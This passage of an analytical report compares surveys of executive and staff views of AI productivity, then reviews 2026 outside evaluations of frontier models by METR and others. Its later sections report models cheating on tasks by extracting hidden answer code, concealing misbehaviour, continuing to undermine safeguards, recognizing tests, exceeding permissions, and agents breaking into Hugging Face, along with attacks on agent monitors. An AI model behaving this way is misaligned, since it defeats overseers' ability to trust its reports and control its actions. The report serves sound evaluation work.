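Smaller surveys, mostly by companies with a commercial interest in the results, find bigger differences between leaders and staff. Section, which sells AI training and benefits if employers think their staff need it, surveyed 5,000 knowledge workers at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the United States, Britain and Canada. According to SmarterX's *New Data Shows a Huge Gap Between Executives and Employees*, 40% of executives said AI saved them more than eight hours a week, while 40% of staff outside management said it saved them no time.

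BCG surveyed 11,749 office workers, divided almost equally between leaders, managers and frontline employees. Among regular AI users, 60% of leaders and 42% of frontline employees said they saved at least a working day each week. BCG advises companies on AI, so it gains if they think they need help.

BCG's comparison probably understates the gap across the whole workforce because it leaves out people who rarely use AI. In the survey, 93% of leaders and 74% of frontline employees were regular users. If only regular users saved a full day, then about 56% of all leaders and 31% of all frontline employees did.

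Executives report saving more time in both surveys, but they may not actually save more. METR's early-2025 trial found that people can believe AI has saved them time when it has slowed them down. The reported savings also seem high given how little most executives in the larger survey use AI. Someone who uses AI for 1.5 hours a week would save eight hours only if that work would otherwise have taken 9.5 hours. However, the executives in the Section and BCG surveys may use AI more, and an agent can keep working while its user does something else.

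Even if executives save more time, early access may not be the reason. They may have better tools, more training or more freedom to choose which tasks to give to AI. None of these surveys, including the one by Yotzov and colleagues, isolates the effect of early access. That would require comparing executives who got a tool before their staff with similar executives who got it when their staff did.

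### Do executives overestimate how much their staff use AI?

The evidence that leaders overestimate how much their staff use AI is weaker. Multiverse, another company that sells training, found that 59% of leaders thought their employees used AI every day, but only 42% of employees said they did. ITPro's *Most executives have no idea how many employees are actually using AI* also reports that 23% of chief executives believed their employees were handing whole tasks to AI, while 8% of employees said they were.

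The software company Asana surveyed 300 executives and 700 knowledge workers in July and August 2026. Sixty-one percent of executives said leadership had full visibility into daily AI use, but only 36% of workers agreed, according to Human Resources Director's *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction* (2026). The respondents were Australian, according to Lagonsin's *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress* (2026), so the result may not apply elsewhere.

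These surveys suggest that many leaders don't know how their staff use AI, but the staff's answers may be wrong too. In Asana's survey, 72% of executives and about half of workers said that employees used AI tools their employer had not approved. Some people might not admit to that even in a survey, so leaders' guesses may be closer to the truth than they look. Usage records would show how staff use approved tools, but not what they do with personal accounts on their phones.

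It is also hard to recruit real executives for commercial surveys. Asana found its respondents through a market research panel. Yotzov and colleagues warn that in paid online surveys of groups such as senior executives, as many as 80% of respondents can be impostors. That figure is extreme, and there is no sign that it applies to Asana's survey, but it is a reason to trust the central banks' panels more.

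### Do executives overestimate what their companies gain?

Nine in ten executives report no benefits from AI so far. A study of euro area firms likewise found no significant overall difference in productivity between those that used AI and those that did not, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026).

But the answer depends on how researchers ask the question. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker in 2025, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. The last two answers imply a productivity gain of their own:

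implied productivity growth = AI's effect on revenue − AI's effect on employment

The executives reported an average productivity gain of 1.8%, but their answers on revenue and employment implied 0.6%. For 2026, they expected a gain of 3.0%, but their revenue and employment answers implied 1.8%. The gap remained when the researchers changed how they converted the survey's answer ranges into numbers.

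This is the strongest evidence that executives overestimate their companies' gains, because it comes from comparing their answers with one another instead of with the opinions of staff elsewhere. Baslandze and colleagues offer a more generous explanation, that the gains are real but take time to show up in revenue, and that better quality may not show up at first either. They note that the gain executives reported for 2025 is about the same as the one implied for 2026, which would be consistent with revenue arriving a year late. But the 2026 figure is the same executives' forecast, so the match can't confirm that they were right about 2025.

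Many leaders seem to have expected too much from AI. Only 3% of organizations told the research firm Gartner that they had met their goals for productivity and savings from AI, according to Moore (2026), in *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity*. Those that missed their targets may still have benefited, since managers sometimes set ambitious goals on purpose.

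Employees may be better judges than managers of whether AI is helping their company. Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes businesses, analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor alongside the finances of American public companies. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Ma writes that employees' feelings about AI were strongly associated with their company's productivity, while managers' optimism had no measurable link to it. The association doesn't establish causation, since people at a thriving company may feel better about AI because they are less afraid of losing their jobs.

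## What outside evaluators have found before release

Staff, software developers and executives sometimes misjudge the AI they use. Outside evaluators could correct them by finding what a company missed or preferred not to publish, and in 2026 they did some of both. They found new weaknesses in the systems that two AI companies use to monitor their own agents, and they disputed some of Anthropic's claims about its research. But there is little public evidence that their work changed any company's decision about when to release a model.

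Much of the public record comes from METR, partly because the US government's testing centre stopped publishing its model reviews in June.

### One assessment of four companies

In early 2026 METR studied whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

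Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their raw chain of thought. The companies also shared private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR concluded that between 16 February and 16 March the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it very hard to shut down.

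No company could have reached this conclusion alone, because none can inspect its rivals' models. But METR tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies on capabilities or safety, so readers learned roughly how large the risk was across the industry but not which company had the most to fix.

METR sent each company a private report, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements. But a company could silently leave the project before giving its approval, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and dropped out. METR mentioned redactions only if it thought they mattered a lot to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

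The reassuring part of the report's conclusion was already becoming outdated when the report came out, nine weeks after the assessment period ended. By then, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

METR did not tie the project to any release. Its *Progress Report* (2026) argues that repeated assessments of a whole company are a more promising way to study misalignment than tests of one model at launch. METR tentatively planned to do another assessment in late 2026.

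### Outside tests of Mythos Preview

METR, Epoch AI and other partners, including government organizations, tested Mythos Preview before its announcement in April. Anthropic summarizes many of the results in its system card without naming the tester.

One tester gave Mythos Preview a machine learning problem whose solution had not been published, so the model could not have remembered the answer. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two. Based on people's attempts at a simplified version of the task, the tester estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to think of, test and implement what Mythos Preview found.

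The model missed the fifth insight partly because it ran short of time. It also judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Anthropic's staff had already reported that the model had a similar weakness in checking its work, so the outside evaluators mostly confirmed the insiders' view on this point. A single task cannot show much about research in general, and this one's clear goal and quick feedback suit AI unusually well.

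Another set of tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete an attack on a simulated corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours. It failed on a range that simulated systems that run industrial equipment. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help. This agreed with Anthropic's finding that the model was too dangerous to release generally.

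Outside testers found exceptions to Anthropic's assessment that Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model yet by essentially every measure it had. An external evaluation found that if a conversation already showed the model undermining its safeguards, the model was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue. Andon Labs told early versions to pursue a single goal in a competitive setting, and they acted more aggressively than Opus 4.6. These findings are useful to anyone who plans to give the model a lot of freedom, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them.

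The outside results on research and hacking are lower bounds on what the model could do, because the testers had an early version and, for the research task, very little time. In the hacking tests, the model was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

### How GPT-5.6 Sol got three different scores

METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on one scoring decision. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would take.

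As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each of its tasks takes an expert. It then runs the model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the expert's time, *h* is the time horizon and *b* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

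eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a time horizon does not measure how long a model can keep running. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, mistakenly gives the horizon as the number of hours the model worked.

GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to score because it cheated so often. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated scores with those attempts excluded and with them counted as successes.

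The last column below, which is not METR's own result, uses the formula with *b* = 1 to illustrate what each horizon would mean for a task that takes an expert a 40-hour week.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Chance of completing a 40-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 22% |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 64% |
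| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Over 87% |

None of these treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Counting it as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks if it had found no shortcut. Leaving the attempts out would make the model look better than it is if it cheats mostly on tasks it cannot otherwise solve.

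The choice matters so much because few tasks are long enough to test a strong model. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it rested partly on OpenAI's own evidence, which an outside test is meant to check.

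The nonprofit SecureBio tested a version of the model without safeguards, which got the highest scores SecureBio had recorded on several expert-level biology tests. It scored 68.3% on a test of advanced bioengineering knowledge, up from 59.7% for GPT-5.5. These results support OpenAI's plan to reserve the riskiest biological abilities for vetted organizations.

METR also reported, based partly on incidents OpenAI had disclosed to it, that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR found the disclosures somewhat reassuring because they showed that OpenAI was catching such behaviour and telling outsiders. It would worry more if far fewer such incidents turned up in a later model, because that model might have learned to hide them. Outsiders who see only good behaviour cannot easily tell whether a model is safe or is good at avoiding detection.

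METR published these findings on 26 June, while only the government-approved partners had the model. This was before OpenAI reported how often the model exceeded its permissions. There is no public sign that OpenAI delayed the general release to fix the problem.

### Ten business days or eleven weeks

METR's tests of Anthropic's later models were mostly quick. In June METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to look for an upper limit to the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to reveal one. METR thought the model probably still couldn't automate research projects lasting several weeks, but METR would have needed harder tasks to establish this by testing alone.

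For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had access to the model for 10 business days and ran a few tests of its own.

METR (2026) had the same 10 days with Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It said it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic wrote that external testing was "consistent with" its own conclusion about the model's research abilities. Both statements can be true, but a hurried reader could easily think METR had confirmed Anthropic's judgement.

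After an 11-week study, METR reached a less reassuring conclusion about Anthropic's July models. During the study, it could also compare the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. Ten days of testing a model would not have revealed how the two versions differed. Lorica notes that even in the longer study, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

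Tests of early snapshots can also miss later changes, because developers can keep training a model after the testers have finished. The version that customers get may be more capable, better behaved or both, and it may have new faults. METR (2026) used an early version of Mythos 5.2 for its observations, which it completed by 23 September and published on 9 November. It found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's last rounds of training on Mythos Preview greatly reduced its reckless behaviour, an improvement that a test of an early version would have missed.

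### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluators need a model to behave in a test as it would in ordinary use. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and estimated that the model considered the possibility that it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test conversations, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 29% of the conversations, all 10 cases come from the other 710. Its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is then 1.4%, compared with 1% across all 1,000.

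That would be a modest error. The error would be much larger if the model recognized nearly every test for one kind of dangerous behaviour, and an average across all the tests could hide this. Outsiders who can reach a model only through its programming interface also have difficulty detecting the problem. They can read the model's written reasoning if the developer allows it, but they cannot look for signs of test recognition that are missing from that reasoning.

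### How much depends on the developer's goodwill

Testing before general release also comes too late for some dangers. AI can harm outsiders before a company releases it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

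In each of METR's main projects in 2026, the company had some control over what METR could see or publish.

| Project | Access | Time | Company's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Risk Report | Four companies' most capable internal models, raw reasoning and private information | Covered 16 February to 16 March | Approved the use of non-public information, but not the report |
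| GPT-5.6 Sol | Final model with and without safeguards; raw reasoning; answers to a questionnaire | Not stated | Had to approve the post |
| Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | Model through a programming interface | 10 business days each | Could edit the summary, but METR signed off the final text |
| Pace of research at Anthropic | Internal data, a private risk report and about 15 interviews | 11 weeks | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had |
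| Hugging Face investigation | Work on OpenAI's premises | Six days | Could redact; the investigators would note important redactions |

OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol were like those for METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI also had to approve. The terms were stricter than those OpenAI had accepted for the four-company project a few months before. METR says OpenAI's review was informally limited to confidentiality and did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

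Money is a smaller problem for METR than access. METR runs on donations, and in August it announced about $71 million in new commitments. Its agreement with Anthropic for these tests is unpaid. But it relies on companies for models and free usage, and any of them could stop providing these. METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement about which redactions to contest in the Frontier Risk Report.

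Companies have good reason to be careful about access. METR's *Updates* page describes two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. The theft of a key to an unreleased model would be much more serious.

### What companies changed as a result

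The best evidence that outsiders find things insiders miss comes from outside researchers who have worked inside the companies. In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had done the same at OpenAI, also successfully. The companies' own staff had evidently not found these weaknesses. They might have if they had spent three weeks looking, but an employee may be reluctant to spend weeks attacking a colleague's work.

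Outsiders have also found gaps in companies' arguments. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the argument left out how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. But outside reviews do not always find serious faults. In March, the month after Opus 4.6 was released, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether the model might sabotage its users or Anthropic, and thought Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly.

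Government testing led to the clearest changes to safeguards, with Anthropic and OpenAI strengthening their filters for dangerous content. METR recommended changes to how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and later published OpenAI's response. Such advice is especially valuable before an open-weight release because the developer cannot take the model back.

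No independent evaluator's finding is publicly known to have delayed a release. News reports attribute the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra to OpenAI's own tests. The government, not an evaluator, asked for the limits on the GPT-5.6 preview.

Outside testing may still affect release dates. A company could postpone a launch by a week to fix a fault and never mention it, and a non-disclosure agreement would stop the tester from mentioning it. But for the same reasons, the public would not know if a company decided to ignore a warning.

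### How to tell whether outside evaluation helps

One useful test would be to compare the faults that each side finds. Suppose a company's staff find 40 serious faults in a model. Outsiders who have not seen that list find 20, of which 10 are also on it. The staff therefore found about half of what the outsiders found, which suggests that they found about half of all the faults. There would then be about 80 in total:

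estimated total = staff's faults × outsiders' faults ÷ faults found by both = 40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80

The two teams together have found 50 faults, so about 30 remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every fault is equally easy to find. But a fault that is hard for one team to find is probably hard for the other, so the true number remaining would usually be higher than the estimate.

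Before reading the outside evaluators' findings, the company could record its planned release date, its safeguards and its estimate of each major risk. An independent body would hold this record and compare it with what the company eventually did. The comparison would help show whether anyone acted on the findings, which a count of faults would not. If almost nothing changed over two years of outside evaluation, the evaluators would be checking the company's work without improving its decisions.

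Some changes that evaluators prompt might also be mistakes, such as a costly delay over a fault that never matters. Researchers should therefore track both the warnings that companies accepted and those they rejected. Companies should have listened more if the rejected warnings often came true after release, but the evaluators were probably too cautious if almost none did.

Developers could also choose at random whether evaluators get two weeks or six with each new model. Researchers could then count the serious faults that customers later discovered, to see whether the extra month was worth the delay. No company releases enough models for a quick answer, but METR alone published evaluations of four Anthropic models between June and November 2026, and several developers could pool their results. Varying the testing time would be easier to justify than releasing some models without any outside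 test.
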